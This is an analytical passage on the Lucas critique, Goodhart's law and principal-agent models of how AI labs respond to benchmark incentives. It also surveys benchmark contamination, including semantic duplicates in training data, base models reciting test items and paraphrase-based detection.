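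Goodhart's own comments complicate this contrast. In the same entry, he writes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, because people have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet a target. He considers his law more general because authorities that set a target may overlook manipulation to claim success. He also explained the British case through people's decisions. After the lending limits ended, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest rates, and some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money.

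Goodhart had an explanation like Lucas's, but his law does not include it. Someone who knows only the law cannot predict whether a particular relation will survive or how much it will change. Lucas could do both in his tax-credit example, where investment responded more strongly than the standard method predicted. Goodhart's law is about regularities that collapse, so it gives no reason to expect a stronger response.

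Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, calls the law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the Lucas critique because Lucas left forecasters a remedy, which is to allow for people's reactions. A forecast that does so can still be wrong, but for other reasons. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), economists adopted this remedy by moving from large systems of equations based on correlations to smaller models of people's beliefs and reactions.

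Goodhart himself later proposed, with Hennessy, a procedure for choosing prediction formulas that people will try to manipulate. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how people would alter their data in response, then chooses the formula that predicts best from the altered data. This requires knowing how much effort or money manipulation takes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to estimate a model of manipulation from data, so that the resulting formula works well even when people know exactly what it is. Doing the same for benchmarks would require knowing how much effort or money a lab needs to raise a score through practice, and how much through real improvement.

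### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which the benchmark examples in the table illustrate.

| Variant | How the relation fails | Benchmark example | Must anyone respond to a reward for the score? |
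|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it | A buyer picks the top scorer of 100 models, which was probably lucky as well as good | No |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which its relation to the goal is different | Near the maximum score, most of the items still unsolved are faulty | No |
| Causal | The person using the proxy intervenes and thereby changes the relation | A team guided by a score teaches its model the test's format without realizing it | No |
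| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy or distorts it | A buyer pays for high scores, and a lab practises for the test | Often |

A properly estimated relation already allows for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. In the example with S = C + G, the slope of 0.8 discounted high scores before any lab targeted the benchmark. The harm from selection depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of sum, a goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the top values.

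Lucas's argument is closest to the cobra effect, Manheim and Garrabrant's name for one form of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. In the cobra effect, an incentive changes people's goals, and they raise the measure in a way that whoever set the incentive had not considered. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

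Even so, "adversarial" is too narrow for what Lucas described. The households in his consumption example aren't working against anyone and don't care whether an economist's equation fits. Similarly, a lab may train its model on benchmark-like tasks because it sincerely believes they make the model better.

### Overfitting and distribution shift

A model has overfitted to a reused test set when it does better on the test's own items than it would on new items of the same kind. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a test score supports a conclusion about new items if the model is independent of the test items and those items are a large random sample. The paper calls drawing such a conclusion a generalization inference. Reusing the test undermines independence, because developers gradually fit the model to the test items.

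Overfitting can happen without any outside reward. A student who tries hundreds of settings against one test set will overfit to it even if nobody else sees the score. The remedy is to draw new items from the same source, but this may not reveal a Lucas break. Suppose a lab has trained its model on thousands of tasks in the style of a benchmark. The model may do as well on new items in that style as on the old ones, so there is no overfitting. Its score may still exaggerate how well it does other work.

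Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference, whatever its cause, between the data people used to build a model or formula and the data they apply it to. A new camera can cause one, and so can a change in behaviour. For someone who estimates capability from scores, each AI model is a data point, and a Lucas break is a distribution shift that occurs because the labs producing the later models have changed how they work.

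The two ideas can be rival explanations for the same result. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, accuracy fell, but it fell less for newer, more accurate models. Overfitting from years of reuse should not have shrunk over time, so, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recounts, they attributed the fall to slight differences in how they had collected the images.

### Performative prediction

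*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a predictive model with parameters θ. (In Lucas's equations θ described people's behaviour; here it describes the predictor.) A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

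In their simplest example, the outcome depends on a feature with slope μ + εθ, where θ is the slope that the predictor uses and ε is the strength of the feedback. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the slope is 0.2 when no predictor is in use. Once people act on a predictor with that slope, the true slope becomes 0.24. Retraining on the new data raises the predictor's slope to 0.24, which moves the true slope to 0.248, and further rounds settle at the stable predictor, whose slope is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. The optimal predictor has a slope of μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33. It overstates the true slope, but it also pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict.

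Buyers who choose models by their scores could set off the same process. They adopt a rule for interpreting scores, labs respond to it, and the buyers have to re-estimate the rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable predictor if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not shift too much when θ changes. Under those conditions, repeated estimates of the relation between a targeted benchmark and capability would eventually stabilize.

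Unlike Lucas's argument, the framework takes D(θ) as fixed, so using the same predictor at two different times must produce the same data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond, instead of modelling what they want. If practice tasks became cheaper, labs would probably buy more of them even if the reward stayed the same, and D would change. Predicting that change requires a model of the labs' choices. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a related point about Lucas. The models he criticized were already dynamic, and he questioned how anyone could know that such a model was right when a new policy might invalidate the evidence for it.

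The trigger also differs. In performative prediction, the outcome changes because someone uses the prediction, whereas a Lucas break follows a change of policy and would occur even if the economist had never shown anyone the forecast.

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) deny that performative prediction merely repackages Goodhart's law. Their counterexample is a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. Nobody has manipulated anything, but the drivers have changed their decisions, so they resemble the households in Lucas's argument more than a lab gaming a test.

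### Construct validity

A construct is the thing a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the construct. A test may lack construct validity from the day it is first used.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes two ways a test can be invalid. In construct underrepresentation, the test omits part of the skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. In construct irrelevance, something other than the skill affects the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular structured format, which can be difficult in itself.

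Their review of 445 benchmark papers suggests that weak validity is common. Of the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of all the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. Classifying the papers also required judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

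Validity theory can accommodate Lucas's concern. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score, which researchers should reassess as evidence accumulates. It says that before basing a decision on scores, they should check that the decision rule has no harmful systemic effects. Standardized tests, for example, can change what schools teach. But this check does not predict how labs will respond.

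### Four hard cases

To help distinguish a Lucas break from similar problems, we can ask whether people would have acted the same way if the rewards for the score had not changed. If they would have, the problem has another cause.

Suppose someone posts a test's items on a website, and a lab's software accidentally collects the page along with millions of others. The model's score rises by more than its capability, just as it would if the lab had cheated, but nobody at the lab made a different decision. This is contamination, which violates the independence between training data and test items required to infer that a model generalizes. It isn't a Lucas break, and replacing the items would fix it. It would be a Lucas break if the lab used to search its training data for test items and stopped because a high score had become more valuable. Replacement items would then help only until they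 leaked too.

If repeated runs of one model vary normally with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 50 will on average score 4.5 points above the model's true mean. This excess is ordinary selection on noise, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and anyone who knows the number of runs can subtract it. If labs had always reported the best of 50, the estimated relation would already include the excess. A Lucas break occurs when labs switch from reporting a single run to reporting the best of 50 because the rewards for high scores have risen. If the rewards rise again and labs try 500 runs, the excess grows to about 6.1 points and the old correction is too small.

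The clearest Lucas case is a lab that buys practice tasks resembling a benchmark because customers have begun to choose models by their scores on it. The lab has changed how it divides its effort in response to a reward. As with any targeting, the relation between score and capability still holds unless the practice raises the score out of proportion to capability.

A test may also have never measured the skill, even before anyone trained for it. This is a failure of construct validity and not a Lucas break, because there was no relation between score and skill for labs to disturb. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and reported a likely example in BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right response is that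 the text doesn't contain the answer. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

The models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues found that their results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, as one would expect if the tests themselves were flawed. However, the other bias tests agree poorly with one another, so "bias" may not be a single thing that one test could measure. Either way, the problem calls for a better test, and modelling the labs' decisions would not help.

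A test with the wrong content can still predict a skill for a time. Models that learned more from their training text might do better at both trivia questions and useful work, so trivia scores would predict how well models do useful work. If a lab then trained its model on trivia alone to win customers, the model's trivia score would no longer predict this. The Lucas critique would cover this failure even though the test never measured the skill.

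## Formal models of how a lab responds to a benchmark

An economist models a lab's decisions by specifying what the lab can do to raise a score, what each option costs and what a higher score is worth to the lab. The relation between score and capability then follows from the lab's choices, so the economist can work out how it changes when the rewards change. The model economists use for this dates from 1991 and was originally about employees.

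### Teachers paid by test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the debate at the time over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In their model, a teacher divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost. The school benefits from all of the tasks but can only pay for what it measures. Because the model keeps the benefit separate from the measurement, a teacher can raise one without raising the other. If the school can test basic skills but not higher-order thinking, the best rate of pay per test point is

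pay per point = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more teaching of basic skills and of higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one raises the cost of the other. σ² measures the noise in the test, and r measures the teacher's dislike of risk.

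Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the test has no noise. If the two tasks do not compete for the teacher's energy (C₁₂ = 0), the school should pay 1 per point, the full value of the skill. If C₁₂ is 0.5, it should pay 0.5, and if C₁₂ is 1, it should pay nothing for test scores, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly.

### A benchmark as a contract with a lab

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted this model to AI benchmarks. A designer publishes a benchmark score, and a lab chooses its efforts in response. The scores on the individual items are

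y = Aa + ε

The vector a lists how much of each kind of effort the lab makes, such as pre-training and different kinds of post-training. The matrix A gives the number of points each unit of effort adds to each item. The random term ε, which has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, represents luck in training and testing. The lab's cost is ½aᵀCa, where C is now a matrix of costs, not capability. Because this cost is quadratic, each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

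The published score is v·y, a weighted sum of the item scores with weights v. The lab wants a high score but dislikes risk to a degree r, so it maximizes

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The last term doesn't depend on a, so it has no effect on the choice of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to a equal to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, and therefore

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Aᵀv is what one more unit of each effort adds to the published score, and C⁻¹ scales that gain down by the cost of the effort. The lab's decision rule, C⁻¹Aᵀv, plays the same role as θ(λ) in Lucas's second pair of equations, with the weights v as the policy.

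Substituting a* into the first equation gives expected item scores of Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M improvability. An entry of M is large when some effort that is easy to make raises the scores on both corresponding items. M stays the same whatever weights the designer picks, as long as A and C don't change.

Suppose society values the items at w. The designer wants the value of the improvements, minus what they cost the lab, minus the cost of the risk the lab bears:

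W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single item and a single kind of effort, this reduces to v* = xw/(x + rs), where w is the item's value, x its improvability, s its noise and r the lab's aversion to risk. If w, x and r are all 1, the best weight is 0.8 when s is 0.25 and 0.2 when s is 4. A noisy item deserves less weight than its value because a cautious lab needs a larger expected reward before it will invest effort in improving the item. If the lab doesn't mind risk (r = 0), the designer should weight each item by its value.

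### Broad effort and benchmark-specific effort

In the model as Haupt and colleagues present it, the value to society depends only on the item scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom separate benefit from measurement, and that separation is easy to restore by adding usefulness, meaning capability, as another outcome with no weight in the published score.

Suppose a lab can put in two kinds of effort. Each unit of broad effort raises both the score and usefulness by one point, while benchmark-specific effort raises only the score. If the lab earns 1 for each point of score, then under the decision rule it puts in 1/c units of each kind of effort, where c is the cost coefficient for that kind.

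| | Broad effort costs 4, benchmark-specific effort costs 1 | Broad effort costs 1, benchmark-specific effort costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad effort | 0.25 | 1 |
| Benchmark-specific effort | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rise in score | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rise in usefulness | 0.25 | 1 |
| Usefulness gained per point of score | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The score rises by the same amount in both cases, but usefulness rises four times as much when broad effort is the cheaper kind. If a unit of usefulness is worth 1 and the designer can reward only the score, the best reward is 0.2 per point in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A reward of 1 in the first case does more harm than good, because the lab spends 0.625 to produce usefulness worth 0.25.

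Doubling the reward would double both kinds of effort, and each point of score would still bring 0.2 or 0.8 units of usefulness. A higher reward changes the relation between score and usefulness only if it changes the mix of efforts. This can happen, for example, when labs already have another reason to make useful models. Suppose customers pay 1 per unit of usefulness and nobody yet rewards the score. Labs then make only broad effort, and usefulness rises by one unit with each point of score. Now suppose labs also receive a reward of 1 per point of score.

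If broad effort costs 4 and benchmark-specific effort costs 1, the score rises from 0.25 to 1.5 and usefulness from 0.25 to 0.5. An observer who assumes that the score still equals usefulness will overestimate usefulness by a factor of three. If the costs are reversed, the score rises from 1 to 2.25 and usefulness from 1 to 2, so the same assumption gives an estimate only an eighth too high. Usefulness doubles in both cases, so the new reward improves the models even when it makes the score an unreliable measure of how much they improved.

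The mix can also change if costs are not quadratic. In an extension, Haupt and colleagues show that M then generally depends on v, so a response measured under one set of rewards may not hold under another. For example, suppose the costs are 4 and 1, but every unit of benchmark-specific effort, including the first, costs an extra 0.5, perhaps because the lab must pay contractors to write practice tasks. With a reward of 0.4 per point, the lab makes no benchmark-specific effort, and score and usefulness both rise by 0.1. With a reward of 1, the score rises by 0.75 and usefulness by only 0.25. Someone who studied labs only at low rewards would see score and usefulness rise equally and find no sign of gaming, although the lab's cost function is the same in both cases.

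### Measuring what improvement costs

Haupt and colleagues tried to estimate the quantities in their model for OLMES, a standard collection of short-answer items from MMLU, HellaSwag and several other benchmarks. They estimated costs using the four-billion-parameter models from EvoLM, a family of small models. Three of these differ only in the amount of pre-training, nine only in the number of worked examples used in training, and nine only in the amount of reinforcement learning, which here means practice on problems whose answers a program can check. For each item, they fitted a straight line relating the chance of a correct answer to the amount of each kind of training, then converted the training into dollars.

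Worked examples were the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35.4%, and pre-training was cheapest for 14.3%. Items in the pre-training group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as items in the worked-examples group. A lab that wants a higher average score would therefore concentrate on items that respond to worked examples and neglect those that need more pre-training.

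These estimates are rough. An item about performing tricks with trained dogs ranked as the 1,489th easiest to improve out of roughly 15,000, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 194th to 13,373rd. The worked examples in EvoLM are all mathematics problems, so they are unlikely to have taught the models anything about dogs. The models may have improved on this item because they got used to the answer format, or by chance. The researchers also excluded items with negative estimated effects, which removed chance losses but kept chance gains.

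To measure noise, they used even smaller models, with 410 million parameters, from eight training runs that differed only in random seed. After allowing for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most likely ending to a passage, and the designers chose wrong endings that weak models have trouble telling from the right one, so small random differences in training can change a model's answer.

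To estimate the value of each item, the researchers used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they wanted AI to automate and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, linked each item to the five most relevant of 24 work activities. When the model assessed the items as work for an AI acting alone, only 6% of the weighted links went to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Between 27% and 29% went to activities where workers wanted little or no AI.

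Each of the 52 mathematics items, among 317 compared, was less valuable to workers than at least one general-knowledge item. This result held when two people linked a subset of 28 items by hand. The full ranking is less reliable, because rankings made with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude correlated with the original at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. Haupt and colleagues also acknowledge that workers' wishes are a narrow definition of value, since they leave out consumers, students and scientists.

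The models in the audit are thousands of times cheaper to train than leading ones, and the researchers could not tell which way this biases the results. The audit also compares kinds of training rather than broad and benchmark-specific effort, so its results can't be used for the 4 and the 1 in the example.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effort needed to raise a score on a specific benchmark. It treats a benchmark made up of many datasets as an election in which the datasets vote for models, and training on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter. For any such benchmark, one can compute the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to reach the top. That number could be used to rank benchmarks by how hard they are to game, but a developer choosing between gaming a benchmark and improving its model broadly would also need to know how much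 effort broad improvement takes.

### Several labs on one leaderboard

So far the lab has been alone, but benchmarks mostly reward labs for beating one another. Haupt and colleagues also analyse two identical labs that compete for a prize. If chance plays a large enough part in who wins, each lab's effort is

a* = βC⁻¹Aᵀv, with β = (winner's prize − loser's prize) / (2√π)

once the weights v are scaled so that the noise in the published score has a variance of 1. A bigger gap between the prizes multiplies every kind of effort by the same factor, so competition alone doesn't change the mix.

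Differences between labs matter more. Suppose one lab has costs of 4 and 1 and its rival has costs of 1 and 4. Both gain 1.25 points and tie on the leaderboard, but the rival's model has gained four times as much usefulness. This uneven inflation makes comparisons between models less reliable, and it arises here even though both labs are equally willing to game the test.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers that each divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics. Each developer weighs winning more head-to-head comparisons against spending less. If they all turn investment into skill in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build the same model. Suppose instead that there are two developers and two skills, and each developer is four times as productive as the other at a different skill.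 Each may then invest only in its own strength, even though the leaderboard rewards both skills equally.

They compared these patterns with ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. When a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, its next models improved by 4.8 points more in that category. Yet some relative strengths and weaknesses persisted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above what its overall level implied in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

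We would expect this catching up if labs work hardest where a ranking exposes a weakness. But Raman and colleagues stress that their data don't show that rankings cause it, and a lab might fix a weakness because customers complain. Their model also leaves out benchmark-specific effort, since a developer can win votes only by improving a skill. The model is therefore relevant to whether labs respond to scores, but not to whether their response breaks the relation between scores and capability.

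Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market that does allow such a break. Six AI providers invest in six capabilities, 51 groups of customers choose among the providers, and 13 benchmarks appear over 40 rounds. Providers don't know exactly how each benchmark weights the capabilities, but they learn from errors in predicting their own scores. If benchmarks weight the capabilities differently than customers do, scores drift away from customer satisfaction once providers discover that investing for the benchmark raises scores faster.

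This can happen even if no simulated provider adopts gaming as a strategy. However, Dave and colleagues themselves chose the mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They mention the Lucas critique only in passing, as an idea related to metric gaming.

### Undoing manipulation when its cost is known

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people alter the data that go into a published prediction formula, and all of their effort is wasted because it doesn't change the outcome the statistician wants to predict. This is like the two-effort example when broad effort is too difficult for anyone to attempt.

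Let β be the formula's slope on some figure, and suppose that raising the figure by a costs ca²/2. A person who raises it by a improves their prediction by βa. They maximize βa − ca²/2, so they choose

a = β/c

The prediction is then too high by β × β/c = β²/c. With several figures, the bias is the sum of β²/c across them. The statistician can remove it by subtracting that sum from the formula's intercept. The slopes stay the same, so people still have the same incentive to manipulate, and the corrected formula gives the right answer when they do.

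The earlier numerical example, in which the slope of capability on score was 0.8 and every lab's score rose by 10 points, fits this model. If labs earn 1 for each point of estimated capability and c is 0.08, each lab raises its score by 0.8/0.08 = 10 points, and the bias is 0.64/0.08 = 8 points. For a model that scores 70, the old formula estimates a capability of 66, and subtracting the bias gives the correct figure of 58.

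Each lab spends 0.08 × 10²/2 = 4 on this and gains nothing, because the formula already allows for it. But a lab that stopped would save 4 and lose 8 points of estimated capability, so all the labs continue. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium that statisticians who care only about accuracy have too little reason to prevent.

Smaller slopes reduce both the bias and the waste, since both depend on β². If a buyer replaced the one benchmark with ten and gave each a slope of 0.08, a lab would raise each score by only 1 point, and the total bias would fall from 8 points to 0.8. This assumes that each benchmark needs its own preparation. If the same preparation raised all ten scores with no more effort than raising one, the bias would be 8 points again.

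The correction is harder when the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a figure. With quadratic costs, they inflate it by a fraction β/c. If the honest slope is 0.8 and c is 2, people facing the uncorrected formula inflate by 40%, and a statistician might divide the slope by 1.4 to get 0.57. But people facing a slope of 0.57 inflate by only 29%, so the new predictions are too low. The right slope β solves

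β + β²/c = 0.8

which gives about 0.61. At that slope people inflate by 31%, and 0.61 × 1.31 is 0.8. The correction is itself a change of policy, so the statistician has to choose a slope that will be right after people have responded to it.

For benchmarks, the honest slope is hard to estimate because there is no period when labs weren't under pressure to raise their scores. Labs are also unlikely to share a single, known cost of manipulating scores. Hennessy and Goodhart point to related work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to eliminate the bias.

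### Costs and technologies change too

The main objection to this approach is that the costs may be no more stable than the relation they are supposed to explain. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) call a parameter structural only if no intervention changes it, and they doubt that technology meets this standard. Firms develop new technology in response to prices, so a policy that changes prices will eventually change the technology.

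The same could easily happen with benchmarks. Suppose broad effort costs 1 and benchmark-specific effort costs 4, so each point of score brings 0.8 of usefulness. When the score becomes valuable, other companies start selling practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, which lowers the cost of benchmark-specific effort to 1. With a reward of 1 per point, the score now rises by 2 and usefulness by 1. An analyst who had carefully measured the original costs would infer from the score that usefulness had risen by 1.6.

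Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez looked for changes of this kind in 184 quarters of American data, using a model of the economy whose parameters could drift. Firms and workers appeared to adjust prices and wages more readily when inflation was high, though economists had been treating that readiness as fixed.

Cogley (2008) questions this evidence in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*. The researchers let only one parameter drift at a time, so when they allowed firms' behaviour to change, they held the central bank's fixed. A change in the central bank's policy could then look like a change in how firms set prices. In work with Argia Sbordone that allowed for a drifting inflation target, Cogley found no compelling evidence that the pricing parameters had changed. An analyst of AI labs could make the same mistake. If labs did more benchmark-specific work, an analyst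 who assumed that the rewards for a score were constant would conclude that the work had become easier.

Parameters can also appear to drift because a model is too simple. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez construct an artificial economy of young and old households whose patience never changes. An economist who models this population as one long-lived household will find that the household's patience seems to shift as the age structure changes. Similarly, someone who estimates a single set of costs for all AI labs may find that the estimates change merely because new labs have joined the leaderboard.

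Cogley accepts the objection's general point that only a correctly specified model is sure to keep the same parameters when policy changes. Since every practical model is an approximation, economists can at most hope that its parameters won't change too much. In *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, a 2015 post on the blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner argues that estimates of supposedly deep parameters depend on how close the economy was to equilibrium when they were made. He concludes that the critique applies to the very models it inspired. A reader replied that Lucas and Thomas Sargent had conceded in 1978 that only evidence, not theory, can establish whether a model is structural.

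A model of labs' costs can still be useful if the costs change slowly compared with the rewards, or if the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. In the two-effort example, suppose the estimates of 4 and 1 could each be wrong by a factor of two. Usefulness then accounts for between 6% and 50% of the rise in score. If the estimates are 1 and 4, the range is 50% to 94%. So an analyst with such poor estimates could still tell whether most of a gain was likely to be real.

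Analysts could also re-estimate the costs after the rewards change to see how stable those costs are. For leading labs, this would require knowing how much they spend on practice tasks and how much on general improvement, but no lab's published results include these figures.

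## Test questions that reach the training data

Outsiders cannot see how much a lab puts into raising a score, but they can look for contamination, which is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. Whether contamination distorts rankings depends on how much more it raises some models' scores than others'.

### How items get in and what they do

Most benchmarks are on the public web, and labs train their models on text collected from it. Questions also spread when people copy test files into code repositories or discuss individual questions in forums and papers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data as one of its reasons.

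Labs try to remove test items by searching their training data for matching strings, but this misses items that are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such items in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained different code that does the same thing. Such duplicates can arise without anyone copying the benchmark, since flattening a list is a common exercise.

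They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, using a language model to judge likely matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

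Test questions can also reach the training data through synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Labs now use models to rephrase existing text on a large scale, so one leaked question can reappear in many wordings. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore expect semantic duplicates to be more common in the unpublished data of other labs.

Training on an item makes the model more likely to produce the same text. On a multiple-choice question, a small shift towards the right option may change the answer. A written solution is harder to recall because the model has to produce many tokens. If each token has a 99% chance of matching the memorized text, the model reproduces a 100-token solution exactly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

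Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured this with small models and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They put up to 3,162 copies of the test set into the training data. With ten copies or fewer, models scored about as well as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped. When the researchers sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

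### Reciting the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four current base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, with none of these in the prompt.

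Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one case it continued through HumanEval in the original order and reproduced a typing error. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
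|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the adjustment is a worst case. It assumes that a model would have failed every item it can recite, which leaves ERNIE with under 4% on HumanEval. The ranking is in doubt even under the much milder assumption that, without the leak, each model would have failed the same fraction of the recited items it got right. ERNIE would then lose first place if that fraction were above about 35%, and come last if it were above about 48%.

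Recitation is good evidence that a model was trained on the test, but a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on it. The strict matching rule excludes paraphrases, and a model can memorize an answer without being able to reproduce the question. The method also works best on base models, which developers of closed models rarely release.

For finished models, researchers can look for knowledge of hidden tests instead. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line, is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the task doesn't mention. These ranges are fairly conventional, so the model might have guessed them. A comparison with its predecessor, Kimi K3, is more informative. While solving tasks, Kimi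 K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on only one. An automatic judge made these counts, which don't show how the rules reached the model.

### Altering the questions

A model that has memorized an answer should do worse when someone changes the wording, names or numbers in a question. This test works on closed models too, but the altered question may be harder. Fodor cites a fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 65% on public physics questions to 26% on regenerated ones. Without a model known not to have trained on the public questions, it's hard to say how much of that fall was due to leaked questions.

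In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared how 47 public models answered original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased questions, so the drop alone would have made clean models look contaminated. After correcting for this, they checked that their method could detect models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. One of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K when they ranked it on paraphrased questions.

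Contamination had little effect on the ranking of the public models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage on the original wording, and the largest advantage was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

However, the method compares models with one another, so it can't detect inflation that they all share. Xiao and Cheng's claim that contamination raises scores for all models rests on earlier studies. Their 47 models also date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, and they differ so much in ability that contamination can't easily change their ranking. The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* are newer and started within about 7 points of each other, so one badly contaminated model could change the order. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*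 (2026) also found that suspicious gains were widespread but differed between models.

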